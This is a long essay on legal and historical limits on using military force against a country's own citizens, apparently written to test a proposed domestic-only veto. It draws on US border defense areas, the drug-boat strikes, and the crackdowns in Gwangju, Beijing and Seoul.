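Since April 2025 the Trump administration has placed federal land along the Mexican border under military control and attached it to existing bases such as Fort Bliss in Texas. There are now six of these national defense areas, in California, Arizona, New Mexico and Texas. Soldiers may detain anyone who enters one without permission for trespassing on a military installation. The administration made this land part of military bases because the Posse Comitatus Act generally stops soldiers from policing the border but not from guarding a base.

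In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New Mexico dismissed about a hundred trespassing charges against migrants because prosecutors had not shown that the defendants knew they were entering a military area. *Military takeover of New Mexico borderlands challenged in court* (Terrill, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the government unlawfully expanded the size and duration of the New Mexico area.

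In April 2026 the Pentagon's general counsel asked whether soldiers could also arrest trespassers who had just left an area. That August the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its authoritative legal advice, concluded that they could, in *Whether the Posse Comitatus Act Prohibits Military Personnel from Making Arrests Outside* (2026).

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion starts with arrests inside a base, where courts have long let soldiers enforce the law because keeping order there serves a military purpose and any effect on civilian law enforcement is incidental. A 2015 statute also lets the secretary of defense designate military or civilian staff to protect the department's property and make arrests. The office then argues that an arrest a few steps outside the base serves the same purpose. It cites three cases in which courts accepted military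 investigations or arrests off base, including one about civilians who stole trucks and copper wire from a naval installation.

The office also answers three objections:

- The 2015 statute mentions duty outside military property only for civilian staff. The office concedes that one could read this as excluding soldiers, but it thinks the limit applies to regular assignments. A soldier who sees an arsonist on the base could still chase him across the boundary.
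- Much of the land is empty, so protecting it may serve no military purpose. The office replies that the statute covers all the department's property, and that a trespasser might be a spy or a terrorist scouting for an attack. Soldiers cannot know until they stop him.
- The reasoning might let soldiers enforce immigration law generally. The office says that other laws limit where the government can create a defense area, and that Congress can add limits.

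It gives no opinion on arrests far from the trespass, and it assumes that the government created the areas lawfully.

In *OLC's Dangerous, and Wrong, Opinion About the Posse Comitatus Act* (2026), Chris Mirasola, a law professor and former Pentagon lawyer, disputes nearly every step of the opinion's reasoning. He argues that the precedents do not support a standing policy of pursuing civilians beyond the base without the police. In one, the Air Force was investigating its own airman and found drugs on his civilian wife, whom it soon released. In another, the military was investigating a Marine, and civilian drug agents arrested his supplier. Mirasola also objects that the Pentagon now helps decide what violates the Act, because it can cite the size of an area it controls as a reason to loosen the rules.

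Mirasola compares the opinion with a 2001 Justice Department memo that held that soldiers fighting terrorism at home would be protecting national security and therefore not executing the laws. The department disowned that conclusion in 2008. In the withdrawal, which the blog emptywheel reproduces, the department still called the military-purpose doctrine well established and rejected only its use in such a general way.

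On the narrow question, the opinion is not outlandish, since few people would want a guard to stop at the fence while an arsonist escapes. The larger problem is that a test based on place works poorly if the executive can change a place's status. The government can create the military area, needs no particular military reason to protect each part of it, and may then act slightly beyond it.

### Drug boats

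The Coast Guard, often with the Navy's help, has long stopped suspected drug boats, seized their cargo and arrested their crews. On September 2, 2025, the US military instead destroyed a boat with 11 people aboard near Venezuela. By December 1, 2026, such strikes had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026).

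*Opinion & Order*, by the federal judge Engelmayer (2026) in New York, describes how the campaign of boat strikes began. On July 25, 2025, President Trump authorized military force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorist organizations. Secretary Hegseth ordered the strikes on August 5, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone on a boat. The Office of Legal Counsel issued its memo on the legality of the strikes on September 5, three days after the first strike.

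The memo is still secret. In *Killing Spree*, Isacson and Walsh, of the advocacy group WOLA, pieced together its reasoning from press reports. The administration claims to be in an armed conflict with 24 Latin American groups, but the full list of groups is also secret. It says that they sell drugs to pay for violence against the United States and its allies. It claims that the cargo is the target and that the people who die are enemy casualties or collateral damage. It also says that it does not need approval from Congress because the strikes are too limited to count as "hostilities". According to CNN, the Pentagon told lawmakers that the president had determined that the smugglers were "unlawful combatants".

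Most outside lawyers who have written about the strikes reject this. An armed conflict with a group requires sustained fighting against an organized force, and smugglers mostly try to avoid the US military. An analysis in Just Security found no legal basis for the strikes under human rights law, or under the law of war even if that law applied. Isacson and Walsh also say the administration contradicts itself by claiming there is a war when the issue is murder but no hostilities when the issue is Congress's approval.

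Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the change by arguing that arrests don't work, because cartels expect to lose about 2 percent of their cargo and budget for it. If true, this is a reason to want a different method, but it does not make smuggling a war.

The Coast Guard still arrests smugglers in the same waters. The US military command for the region told the Pentagon's inspector general that it could not publicly describe how it chooses between an arrest and a lethal strike. Nobody outside the government can therefore check why two similar boats on the same route might fall under different authorization rules, with one crew going to court and the other killed by a missile.

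### Whether the same reasoning could apply at home

In March 2025, before the government attacked the boats, Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law for wars and invasions, against suspected members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua on American soil. The government then flew 137 Venezuelan men to a prison in El Salvador without giving them a hearing. In April the Supreme Court ruled that anyone facing removal under the Act must get notice and a chance to go to court, but the government had already removed the 137 men.

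No such strike is known to have occurred inside the United States, and one would face serious legal obstacles. The Justice Department's *Extraterritorial Effect of the Posse Comitatus Act* (1989) concluded that the Act does not apply outside US territory, so it never protected the boat crews, but it would apply to a strike in Miami. The Constitution also protects people there, and police can usually arrest a suspect.

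But the claimed power has few obvious limits of its own. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat who has read the memo, said that it "would not constrain any use of force anywhere in the world". In a separate memo on the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the Office of Legal Counsel wrote that the law of war permits killing civilians who take part in hostilities by assisting "war-sustaining activities". Just Security notes that the office cited no authority for this. If carrying cocaine counts as a war-sustaining activity, laundering the profits in Miami presumably does too, and the same reasoning would then apply to people inside the United States.

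In December 2025 Senator Jack Reed asked General Gregory Guillot, who commands US forces in North America, whether he would attack a group on the secret list if ordered to do so on American soil. Guillot said he would consult lawyers and take any questions to his superiors, but would "definitely execute" an order he was confident was lawful. The exchange appears in the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Administration’s Deployment of the National Guard* (2025).

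When reporters then asked what he would do if he still had doubts after that, his spokesperson replied that the command "does not designate terrorist organizations", according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Willing to Attack “Designated Terrorist Organizations” Within America, General Says* (2025). The answer was evasive, but it accurately describes how the decision is divided, since a general may question an order but somebody above him decides who the enemy is.

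### A citizen as the enemy

Anwar al-Awlaki was a Muslim cleric born in New Mexico who joined al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. American officials believed he had helped plan attacks, including the attempt to blow up an airliner over Detroit in December 2009. A CIA drone killed him in Yemen on September 30, 2011. Yemen had put him on trial in absentia in November 2010, but the United States had never charged him over the attacks.

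The Obama administration's lawyers argued in a secret 2010 memo that Anwar al-Awlaki's U.S. citizenship did not protect him from being killed because he was an enemy leader in a war Congress had authorized, posed a continuing and imminent threat, and could not feasibly be captured. The executive branch made all these judgments itself. His father sued in 2010 to stop the killing, but a federal judge, John Bates, ruled that the father lacked the right to sue and that the decision belonged to the elected branches. Bates found the result unsettling because the government needed a judge's approval to wiretap an American overseas but claimed that no judge could review a decision to kill one.

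Senator Rand Paul later asked whether the president could order a drone strike on an American inside the United States. Attorney General Eric Holder replied on March 4, 2013 that the government had no intention of doing so and preferred to rely on the police. But he said he could imagine an extraordinary case in which the president might lawfully use lethal military force at home, citing Pearl Harbor and the September 11 attacks.

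Paul held the Senate floor for almost thirteen hours in protest. Holder then sent a second letter, saying that the president could not use an armed drone to kill an American "not engaged in combat on American soil". The letter reassured many people, but Holder did not define combat. Al-Awlaki was not shooting at anybody when he died, but the administration considered him a lawful target because of what it believed he was planning.

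A test based on the target's citizenship would have required approval for killing al-Awlaki, but it would not have protected bystanders. In May 2013 the US government acknowledged that its counterterrorism drone strikes had killed four Americans, of whom it had specifically targeted only al-Awlaki. His sixteen-year-old son was one of the other three.

### Hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 a man stole a motor glider and circled over Frankfurt, threatening to crash it into the European Central Bank. He landed safely, but the incident helped persuade Germany to pass a law in 2005 letting the defense minister order the air force to shoot down a plane that someone was about to use as a weapon.

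The Constitutional Court struck this power down on February 15, 2006, for two reasons. It classified such an attack as a very serious accident, and at the time it read the constitution as not allowing military weapons in response to one. It also held that shooting down innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere objects and violate their human dignity. The state could in principle shoot down a plane that carried only attackers. The judges also doubted that a minister with a few minutes to decide would know for certain what was happening on board.

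Some ministers looked for ways around the ruling. Wolfgang Schäuble, the interior minister, proposed changing the constitution so that an attack of this kind would count as something close to war. Franz Josef Jung, the defense minister, said in 2007 that he would order a plane shot down anyway if there were no other way to protect the public.

In 2012 Germany's constitutional court accepted the use of military weapons at home in catastrophic emergencies. A year later it ruled that the whole cabinet must make that decision, even when time is short. Germany therefore requires a collective decision in the situation where delay could do the most harm. The court presumably understood this and thought that leaving the decision to one minister was worse.

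### Civil war, annexed land and computer networks

A civil war takes place at home and mostly between citizens, but both sides fight it as a war. In 1861 President Abraham Lincoln blockaded the ports of the rebelling Southern states before Congress had authorized a war. The Supreme Court upheld the blockade 5 to 4 in the Prize Cases of 1863, and held that it was up to the president to decide whether the rebellion was large enough to treat as a war. Requiring a judge to approve each battle would have been absurd, but a president with the power to decide when a rebellion is a war could also call a much smaller revolt a civil war.

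Governments can also change which territory counts as domestic. Russia declared four Ukrainian regions part of its territory in 2022, and Russian law has since treated fighting there as defense of the homeland. If Russia had a domestic veto defined by place, annexation would extend it on paper to people whose country Russia was invading. A state that occupies land without annexing it can keep that land outside its domestic territory and hold millions of people under military rule for decades. In the West Bank, Israel applies military law to Palestinians and mostly civilian law to Israeli settlers, so a Palestinian and a settler who live near each other can be tried in different courts for the same offense.

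Location is even less useful for deciding which rules apply on computer networks. Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon took over hundreds of small routers in American homes and offices to hide attacks on American infrastructure. In late 2023 the FBI got court permission to delete the malware from these routers remotely. The military would not have needed a warrant to attack the hackers' own machines in China, even though the target was the same group. If an automated defense traced an attack from one machine to the next, the rules that applied to it could change several times a minute.

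### The power to classify

The most important decision in these cases is which authorization rules an operation falls under, and it is made before anyone approves force. If the official who wants to use force also makes this decision, that official can avoid the stricter rules, and the judge may never receive a request for approval.

By a rough estimate, the three independent approvers from the earlier example would stop about 66 percent of the unlawful orders they received, since one refusal is enough to block an order. If the president could get nine out of ten such orders classified as external, the approvers would see only a tenth of them and stop about 7 percent. Adding more approvers would hardly help, because they would still see only that tenth.

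Once the president has classified a use of force as domestic or external, the classification is hard to resist inside the American executive branch. A February 2025 executive order made the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on all the branch's employees. That month Hegseth also dismissed senior military lawyers, saying he did not want "roadblocks" to presidential orders. Charles Young, a senior Pentagon lawyer, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the department must presume that a presidential order to mobilize troops is lawful. An army needs some such presumption, since it could not function if every lieutenant reopened the legal argument, but the presumption also means that troops receive a mistaken or dishonest classification from the top as settled fact.

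Criminal law is a weak deterrent, since the Office of Legal Counsel knows of only two prosecutions under the Posse Comitatus Act, both from 1879. In *Domestic Military Deployments After Trump v. United States*, Mirasola argues that the Supreme Court weakened such laws further in 2024, when it gave presidents at least a presumption of immunity for official acts.

Courts can overrule a classification, as they did for the National Guard. Guillot testified that the federalized troops in Oregon and Illinois had stopped protecting federal property after judges ruled against the mission. Those challenges worked because the deployments were public and state governments could sue over them. Secret lists and memos are much harder to challenge. The ACLU, one of the groups suing for the boat memo's release, reports in *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo*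 (2026) that the court found the Pentagon had treated the memo as its "effective law and policy" on the strikes. But Engelmayer also held that presidential privilege might protect the whole document. When he asked for details of who had seen it, the government replied that sharing them with him even in private would violate the separation of powers. He rejected that argument in October 2026, more than a year after the first strike.

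A law could prevent the person who wants to use force from deciding whether it counts as domestic or external. For example, it could treat all force on national territory as domestic until a court ruled otherwise, with a narrow exception for incoming missiles and similar attacks. An officer who is unsure can now rely on a memo he may not be allowed to read, but under this rule he would have to ask for approval.

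### The reply that most cases are clear

Defenders of the distinction can fairly say that every legal category has hard cases, and that most of what armies and police do is easy to classify. The Federalist's *Trump’s Use Of National Defense Resources To Protect The Border Is Legal* (2026) makes a similar point about the August opinion, which it describes as a matter of a few extra steps past a property line on a 60-foot strip of federal land. The strip is wider than that in places, since the government transferred about 110,000 acres in New Mexico alone, but an arrest just past a boundary is still very different from a military takeover.

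This is a good reply if the worry is about honest officials, who will classify nearly all operations correctly and ask for advice on the rest. It is weaker against someone planning a coup, who needs only one operation to be misclassified and can create the ambiguity beforehand by transferring land to the army or adding a group to a list. The share of ordinary operations that are clear is therefore little guide to how well the veto would work when it was most needed.

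A false label works only if the people who carry out the order also believe it. Soldiers may hesitate if they can see that the "foreign fighters" are local university students, but automated weapons would act on whatever classification their operators entered.

The first premise therefore holds best if the law defines domestic force by place and someone other than the president decides doubtful cases. A president who sent drones against parliament could not plausibly claim the building was abroad. Such a rule would not have protected al-Awlaki or the boat crews, but killing them did not help anyone seize power in Washington. The rule's weak point would be the exception for foreign invaders, which Forethought's proposal includes and any country would want. Trump's April 2025 order on the defense areas was meant to stop people from crossing the border illegally, yet its title included "Repelling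 Invasions".

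## National armies that were turned on their own citizens

On May 13, 1980, the South Korean general Chun Doo-hwan told an American commander that North Korea was secretly behind the student protests in Seoul and might soon invade. The commander saw no sign of an invasion and suspected that Chun wanted an excuse to take over the presidency. Five days later, South Korean soldiers trained to fight North Korean invaders attacked protesters in Gwangju, a city in the southwest.

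The domestic-only reply's second premise is that leaders will respect the line between domestic and external force, or that somebody can make them. Gwangju in 1980, Beijing in 1989 and Seoul in 2024 are hard tests of this premise because each time the leadership sent in soldiers whose main job was to fight wars.

### Gwangju, May 1980

The assassination of President Park Chung-hee in October 1979 left South Korea with a weak civilian president. On December 12, Chun Doo-hwan and a group of fellow officers overthrew the army's leaders and took control of it. On the night of May 17, 1980, the authorities extended martial law to the whole country, closed the universities and the National Assembly, and arrested opposition leaders. When people in Gwangju protested the next day, the martial law command used brigades of the Special Warfare Command, the army's airborne special forces, against them.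 South Korean law did not prevent this, because martial law put soldiers in charge of public order.

An American general shared command of part of the South Korean army, but this did not prevent the government from using the army at home. According to the U.S. State Department's *United States Government Statement on the Events in Kwangju, Republic of Korea* (1989), the Combined Forces Command existed solely to defend South Korea against external attack. Each country assigned certain units to it but could take them back by giving notice. The American commander, General John Wickham, could point out that a withdrawal weakened the defense against the North, but he could not refuse it. The special forces were not normally under the joint command, so South Korea did not have to give notice before sending them to Gwangju.

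The joint command was more involved with the 20th Division, one of the few regular army units with riot training. South Korea had withdrawn the division from the command after Park's assassination and returned only part of it. On May 16, it gave notice that it was withdrawing that part too. Korean officials then asked the Americans for their view on sending the division to Gwangju. Wickham and the American ambassador, William Gleysteen, consulted Washington and reluctantly accepted this as better than leaving the special forces there. Gleysteen later said that the United States had "approved" the move. The State Department argues that the word makes no difference, because South Korea could legally move the division without American approval.

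The statement is an interested party's defense of itself. *Making Amends* (Engel, 2024) describes it as the culmination of an effort to reduce anti-American feeling in South Korea. The American journalist Tim Shorrock argues in *5.18* that declassified files contradict the statement's claim that Washington did not know in advance that special forces were going to Gwangju. *Gwangju and the Fort Benning Connection* (Shorrock, 2023) reports that South Korea's truth commission has asked the United States for more than 200 documents about communications within the joint command. Advance knowledge would make American officials more culpable, but it would not by itself have given Wickham a veto.

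Washington had leverage outside the agreement because South Korea relied on American protection. Officials decided not to threaten to withdraw that protection, since they feared North Korea would take advantage. Chun's group had ignored even the notice requirement in December 1979, when it moved troops under the joint command into Seoul. Wickham protested and refused to meet Chun for two months, but Chun stayed in charge.

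The best-known refusal in Gwangju came from Ahn Byung-ha, the provincial police chief, who would not let his officers use guns against the protesters. Chun's security command later detained and tortured him. His decision protected people from the police, but the army was already there and did the shooting.

The special forces pulled back to the edge of the city on May 21, and the army retook the city on May 27. Gleysteen had warned the government against using the special forces again. Most of the soldiers came from the 20th Division, but special forces led the final assault on the provincial capital building, wearing regular army uniforms to hide who they were. A rule that let one unit into the city and kept another out would have been hard to enforce from a distance.

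The truth commission found that soldiers killed 166 people in Kwangju, 135 of them by gunfire (*May 18 Truth Commission, "Soldiers Fired at Least 50 Shots"*, 2023). *South Korea's Kwangju Incident Revisited* (Plunk, 1985) gives the official death toll of the time, 191, which included soldiers and police. Families reported dozens of people missing, so the true number may be higher. People still dispute who gave the orders to shoot, and critics in 2024 called the commission's report on that question insufficient, according to The Asia Business Daily.

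In 1996 a South Korean court convicted Chun of treason and murder. By then he had served more than seven years as president, and the government pardoned him the following year.

### Beijing, June 1989

China's army answers to the Communist Party, and in 1989 the party's real leader was Deng Xiaoping. On May 17, after weeks of protests centered on Tiananmen Square, Deng decided at a meeting in his home to impose martial law. General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite field army stationed in neighboring Hebei province. On May 18 he received an order to bring 15,000 armed soldiers and 200 to 300 armored vehicles to Beijing by May 20.

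For decades Xu's response was known mainly from memoirs and secondhand accounts. In November 2025 a six-hour video of his secret 1990 court-martial appeared online, and Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives a condensed English version. The historian Joseph Torigian, in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (2026), and The New York Times, in *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*, both treat the video as genuine. The recording is good evidence of what the court heard, though Xu was defending himself and disputed some of the testimony.

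Xu told the court that he had called the protests a political problem that needed a political solution. He had argued that if force was necessary, the police and the paramilitary armed police should be enough, and the field army could wait in the suburbs. He said that the lines were clear in war, but here good and bad people were mixed together. When his superiors insisted that the order go through him, he replied, "Superiors can appoint me, and they can also dismiss me." He passed the order to his army by telephone but said he would not take part.

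The next day his fellow officers persuaded him to lead the troops after all, and he began giving instructions. He did not know that the leadership had decided the night before to remove him. The court sentenced him to five years in prison.

Prosecution witnesses said Xu had demanded that the national legislature consider the deployment and that the state, not the party, issue the order. Xu admitted suggesting that the legislature could discuss it, because the constitution had made the army part of the state, but he denied questioning the party's authority. Torigian thinks Xu's version is probably closer to the truth, but allows that Xu may have played down his words to avoid a harsher sentence. No rule required the legislature's consent. The constitution let the cabinet impose martial law in parts of Beijing, and the legislature usually approved what the party wanted.

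Zhao Ziyang, the head of the party, refused to carry out the decision, seven retired generals wrote a letter asking for a peaceful solution, and most of the party's top committee thought martial law was a terrible idea. With a distributed veto, any one of these people could have stopped the deployment. They might not have used it, however, because they had spent their lives in the party and believed that rejecting Deng meant rejecting the party, and by the earlier arithmetic, approvers who all defer to the same man add little protection.

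Crowds stopped the 38th Group Army when it first tried to enter Beijing on May 20. On the night of June 3 the army forced its way in, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, or thousands by some estimates. The government has never allowed an independent count.

Xu's refusal did not keep his soldiers out of the city. He argued in his defense that they would have enforced martial law whether or not he led them. Akagi, the Japanese minister who refused to send troops against protesters in 1960, succeeded because replacing him would have been politically damaging, whereas the Chinese leadership replaced Xu overnight.

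### Seoul, December 2024

At about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. He sent troops to the National Assembly and the election commission. The troops included soldiers from the Special Warfare Command, whose brigades had attacked people in Gwangju 44 years earlier.

The law was much stronger this time. The constitution allows martial law only in a war or a similar emergency, requires the cabinet to deliberate first, and obliges the president to lift it if a majority of the Assembly's members demand this. Kim (2026) reports in the Associated Press's *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that Yoon called eleven cabinet members to his office shortly before the announcement, but several testified that he only told them what he had decided. He notified nine others too late or not at all. Yoon was willing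 to skip the required deliberation, so the Assembly's vote was the only legal check left that night.

General Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, had written a memo the day before about sealing off the Assembly with a counterterrorism unit. During the operation, Yoon told him to have soldiers enter the chamber and carry the lawmakers out one by one, and Lee passed on an order to remove them. The court made these findings in its September 2026 verdict on five senior commanders, which Choi (2026) describes in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*.

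Officers below the generals slowed the operation. Special forces helicopters needed the Capital Defense Command's permission to enter the restricted airspace over central Seoul, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang withheld it for about forty minutes, until his superiors allowed the flight. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had been ordered to drag lawmakers out of the Assembly, told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading there. Soldiers at the building scuffled with staff but mostly held back. General Park An-su, the martial law commander, banned tasers and blank rounds, though he also issued the decree that outlawed political activity.

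Lawmakers climbed fences to get in, and at about 1 a.m. all 190 who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law, more than the 151 needed. Yoon lifted it a few hours later, and nobody had died.

Lee argued that his men had gone in unarmed and had not used force. The court counted this in his favor at sentencing, but it attributed the lack of violence to field commanders and soldiers who carried out their task passively, and to citizens who resisted. This passivity resembles the shirking that Dahl and colleagues found in nonviolent campaigns. The memory of 1980 may have made the soldiers more reluctant. In a speech published by South Korea's presidential office, a politician said that the spirit of Gwangju saved the living that night, though a politician has obvious reasons to say so.

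The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and a trial court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026. He maintains that he acted within his powers to alert the public to a political crisis. The appeals court is due to rule on January 26, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for denying the cabinet its right to deliberate.

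Courts have also punished the officers who obeyed him. The five senior commanders received between 9 and 18 years in prison, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). A month earlier, the heads of two special forces units at the Assembly had received 12 and 10 years, according to the Segye Ilbo's *법원, '계엄 가담' 김현태 징역 12년 선고* (2026). But in October 2026 a court acquitted two former generals whom prosecutors had accused of helping to plan martial law in a fast-food restaurant, as The Korea Herald reported in *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026).

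Officers have been imprisoned both for refusing orders to use force against citizens, as Xu was, and for complying, as the South Korean commanders were. An officer who receives such an order therefore has to guess who will later judge it.

### The drones over Pyongyang

Another of Yoon's convictions shows a gap in the domestic-only reply. Prosecutors accused him of sending drones over Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. On December 4, 2026, an appeals court cut his sentence for this from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). His former defense minister also received 23 years.

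A veto on the use of military force at home would not have applied to the flights over North Korea's capital. But a president who can start a border crisis quickly and in secret can also create the emergency that seems to justify deploying troops at home. If North Korea had fired back, even honest people with the power to veto martial law might have approved it, because the attack would have been real.

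This makes the second premise harder to satisfy than it first appears. Leaders can use foreign forces abroad for a domestic purpose, so keeping those forces physically out of domestic politics isn't enough. Approvers would need to know what the government had been doing across the border before they could judge an emergency at home.

### Whether an external mission keeps an army out of domestic coercion

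All three armies had foreign enemies to prepare for, but their leaders still used them against their own citizens. Three cases cannot show how common this is, or whether armies with foreign enemies are generally used less at home.

In *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999), Michael Desch argues from case studies that civilians control their armies most easily when the main threats are foreign. He reasons that a foreign threat unites politicians, gives the army a job and makes it depend on public support. The political scientist Harold Lasswell had earlier predicted the opposite, that constant danger from abroad would hand power to the generals.

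Desch's predictions for civilian control depend on both kinds of threat:

| | High external threat | Low external threat |
|---|---|---|
| **High internal threat** | Poor | Worst |
| **Low internal threat** | Good | Mixed |

Desch calls an external orientation "necessary, though not always sufficient" for firm control. South Korea in 1980 arguably belongs in the top left box, because it faced North Korea and large protests at once. Desch expects an army in that position to hesitate before seizing power, because it might lose a war, but Chun seized power anyway.

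The larger problem is that Desch measures whether civilian or military leaders prevail when they disagree, not how often an army is used on citizens. A fully obedient army would have carried the lawmakers out of the chamber in Seoul. On Desch's measure, Colonel Cho's refusal to help a civilian president looks like a failure of civilian control, even though the Assembly he was protecting was also civilian. Desch's theory is mainly about restraining generals, while the distributed veto is often motivated by fear of a president.

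Milan Svolik (2012) observes in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* that police and security agencies cannot handle an uprising of tens of thousands, so soldiers are a dictator's last resort. But soldiers with enough weapons and privileges to crush an uprising can also overthrow the dictator. Tunisia's rulers therefore kept their army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. They still used it against a general strike in 1978 and bread riots in 1984, and sent it straight back to barracks each time.

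Svolik's mathematical model predicts that the military is most likely to intervene in politics when the threat from the population is moderate. When the threat is low, the ruler does not need the army. When it is very high, he gives the army whatever it wants, so it has no reason to intervene openly. At moderate levels, the ruler and the army bargain by threatening each other, and either may go too far. Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, tested this prediction on original data from many countries and found support for it.

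The danger to rulers is considerable. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite figures showing that the military was involved in almost half of all changes of leader in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. These figures do not measure how much an external mission reduces repression.

If Svolik is right, rulers have avoided using armies for domestic coercion partly because they fear those armies. He quotes the philosopher David Hume, who wrote that even a tyrant had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". Automated forces would weaken that check, though the few people who control the machines might gain the same leverage over the ruler.

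### When soldiers refuse, and what the record leaves out

Stephan and Chenoweth found a more than fourfold effect when soldiers defect, but a president or protester cannot use that figure to estimate how likely a particular army is to defect.

Svolik's account of the Arab uprisings of 2011 suggests that soldiers' stakes in the regime matter more than their training for foreign war. Tunisia's neglected army had little to lose when Ben Ali's government began to fall. Many Syrian officers belonged to the president's Alawite minority and fought for him because they feared they would fall with him. Egypt's generals abandoned their president and tried to keep their privileges under the next government. The account compares only a few countries after the event, which makes it easy to fit an explanation to each.

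Saudi Arabia sent 1,200 troops to help Bahrain's monarchy. This was a foreign operation for the Saudi government, so a Saudi veto on domestic coercion alone would not have covered it. A ruler whose judges refused to approve a drone launch might likewise ask an ally for drones.

The record also has a serious selection problem, because rulers rarely announce that they decided against sending troops they expected to disobey. Suppose 100 rulers face large protests. Sixty correctly expect the army to refuse and never give the order. The other 40 give it, and 10 armies refuse. A historian who counted only the cases where the order was given would find a refusal rate of 25 percent, although 70 of the 100 armies were unwilling.

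Even actual refusals are hard to count. Svolik reports that Tunisia's army chief defied Ben Ali's orders in 2011, but later accounts have questioned whether he ever received an order to shoot. If officers delay a convoy to avoid carrying out an order, they may leave no record of refusing. Even where a court recorded what Xu said, the record took 35 years to become public.

Other cases are missing because governments suppressed opposition without needing the army, which makes armies look more restrained than their governments. Dragu and Przeworski (2018) argue in *Preventive Repression* that rulers stay in power mostly by preventing opposition from organizing, and that they leave this to specialized security agencies. If the secret police arrest the organizers in time, no crowd forms and the army stays in barracks. China has built up its riot police since it sent tanks into Beijing in 1989,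 so another decade without tanks there would be little evidence of whether its leaders would use them.

Outward-looking armies may well be used less at home, but neither Desch nor Svolik establishes this. The cause could also run the other way, because a government that faces little unrest at home can focus its army on foreign threats. The uncounted refusals are more worrying for the domestic-only reply. If many rulers held back because they expected soldiers to disobey, automation would remove a much larger protection than the historical record shows.

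### Refusal and law

Neither refusal nor law stopped the killing in Gwangju. The joint command could not keep control of South Korea's units, martial law authorized the deployment, and the police chief who refused did not command the soldiers. In Beijing, the outcome depended on obedience. One general's refusal had little effect because his army would move without him and no law gave his objection legal effect.

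Martial law in Seoul ended because the law gave 151 lawmakers the power to end it and reluctant soldiers gave them time to reach the chamber. Without that delay, troops might have emptied the building before the vote. If lawmakers had not voted to end martial law, the soldiers would have had no clear legal reason to leave, and their reluctance might have faded by morning.

The second premise therefore gets only partial support. South Korea did make a president respect the line between using force at home and abroad, but its main safeguard could only stop martial law after it had begun, and legislators had to climb over a fence to use it. The airspace rule came closer to a distributed veto, since the helicopters could not lawfully enter until another command agreed. It held for about forty minutes, because the colonel who refused entry had superiors who could approve it.

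## Why combat troops are poor at crowd control, and whether that protects citizens

Munenori Akagi in Tokyo and General Xu Qinxian in China both argued, partly on practical grounds, that soldiers were the wrong people to send against protesters. If they were right, citizens have some protection that does not depend on any law. An army built to destroy tanks is poorly suited to controlling a crowd, so a ruler may hesitate to send it, and its officers have a respectable reason to object. This would support the third premise of the domestic-only reply, because a force that works badly at home is hard to redirect there even when nobody forbids it.

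Several things make combat troops hard to use against crowds. Soldiers learn to advance on an enemy who shoots at them, while riot police learn to hold a line and leave people a way out. Soldiers armed with rifles have few options between threatening people and killing them. Controlling a city takes thousands of troops, who cannot prepare for war in the meantime. Soldiers who shoot civilians may face prosecution, their units may split over the shooting, and the public may stop trusting the army.

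American defense officials have complained about such missions for decades. Angeloni and Tremitiere quote Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci, who told Congress in 1988 that the armed forces should not become a police force or divert resources from their own missions. In 2024 General Daniel Hokanson, then head of the National Guard Bureau, said that the Guard's work on the Mexican border had no military training value. Neither man was resisting a coup, but an objection about readiness is easier to raise than a constitutional one because a general can make it without accusing the president of anything.

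### Kent State, 1970

In May 1970 the Ohio National Guard went to Kent State University after days of protest against the Vietnam War. According to the President's Commission on Campus Unrest's *On the Kent State Tragedy* (1970), 28 guardsmen fired at least 61 shots in about 13 seconds on May 4, killing four students and wounding nine. The closest student killed was at least 85 yards away. Four of the 13 students were shot from behind. The three senior officers present said nobody had ordered the men to fire. One of these officers hit guardsmen on their helmets with a stick to make them stop.

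The guardsmen at Kent State had slept for an average of three hours the night before, and some of the students had thrown rocks at them. They carried loaded rifles from the moment they stepped on campus, so each man needed only to flick a switch before he could fire, as The Harvard Crimson's *Commission Asks Ban on Live Ammo* (1970) reported. The commission wanted the Guard to stop routinely issuing loaded rifles for student demonstrations. A federal grand jury later indicted eight guardsmen, according to DocsTeach's *Campus Scene, Kent State University (OH)*, but a judge acquitted them before the defense presented its case.

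The Detroit riots of 1967 suggest that deaths like these owe more to poor preparation than to combat training. Michigan first told its Guardsmen to shoot looters, and the federal government then took command and told them to use minimum force. Angeloni and Tremitiere report that Guardsmen killed at least eleven civilians. Regular Army paratroopers, who had far more combat training, patrolled another part of the city and fired only 201 rounds, according to the Kerner Commission, which President Johnson appointed to study that summer's riots.

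### Bloody Sunday, 1972

British troops had been in Londonderry, Northern Ireland, since August 1969 to aid the civil authorities. On January 30, 1972, thousands of people marched there against the imprisonment of suspected terrorists without trial. The army brought in a parachute battalion to arrest any rioters.

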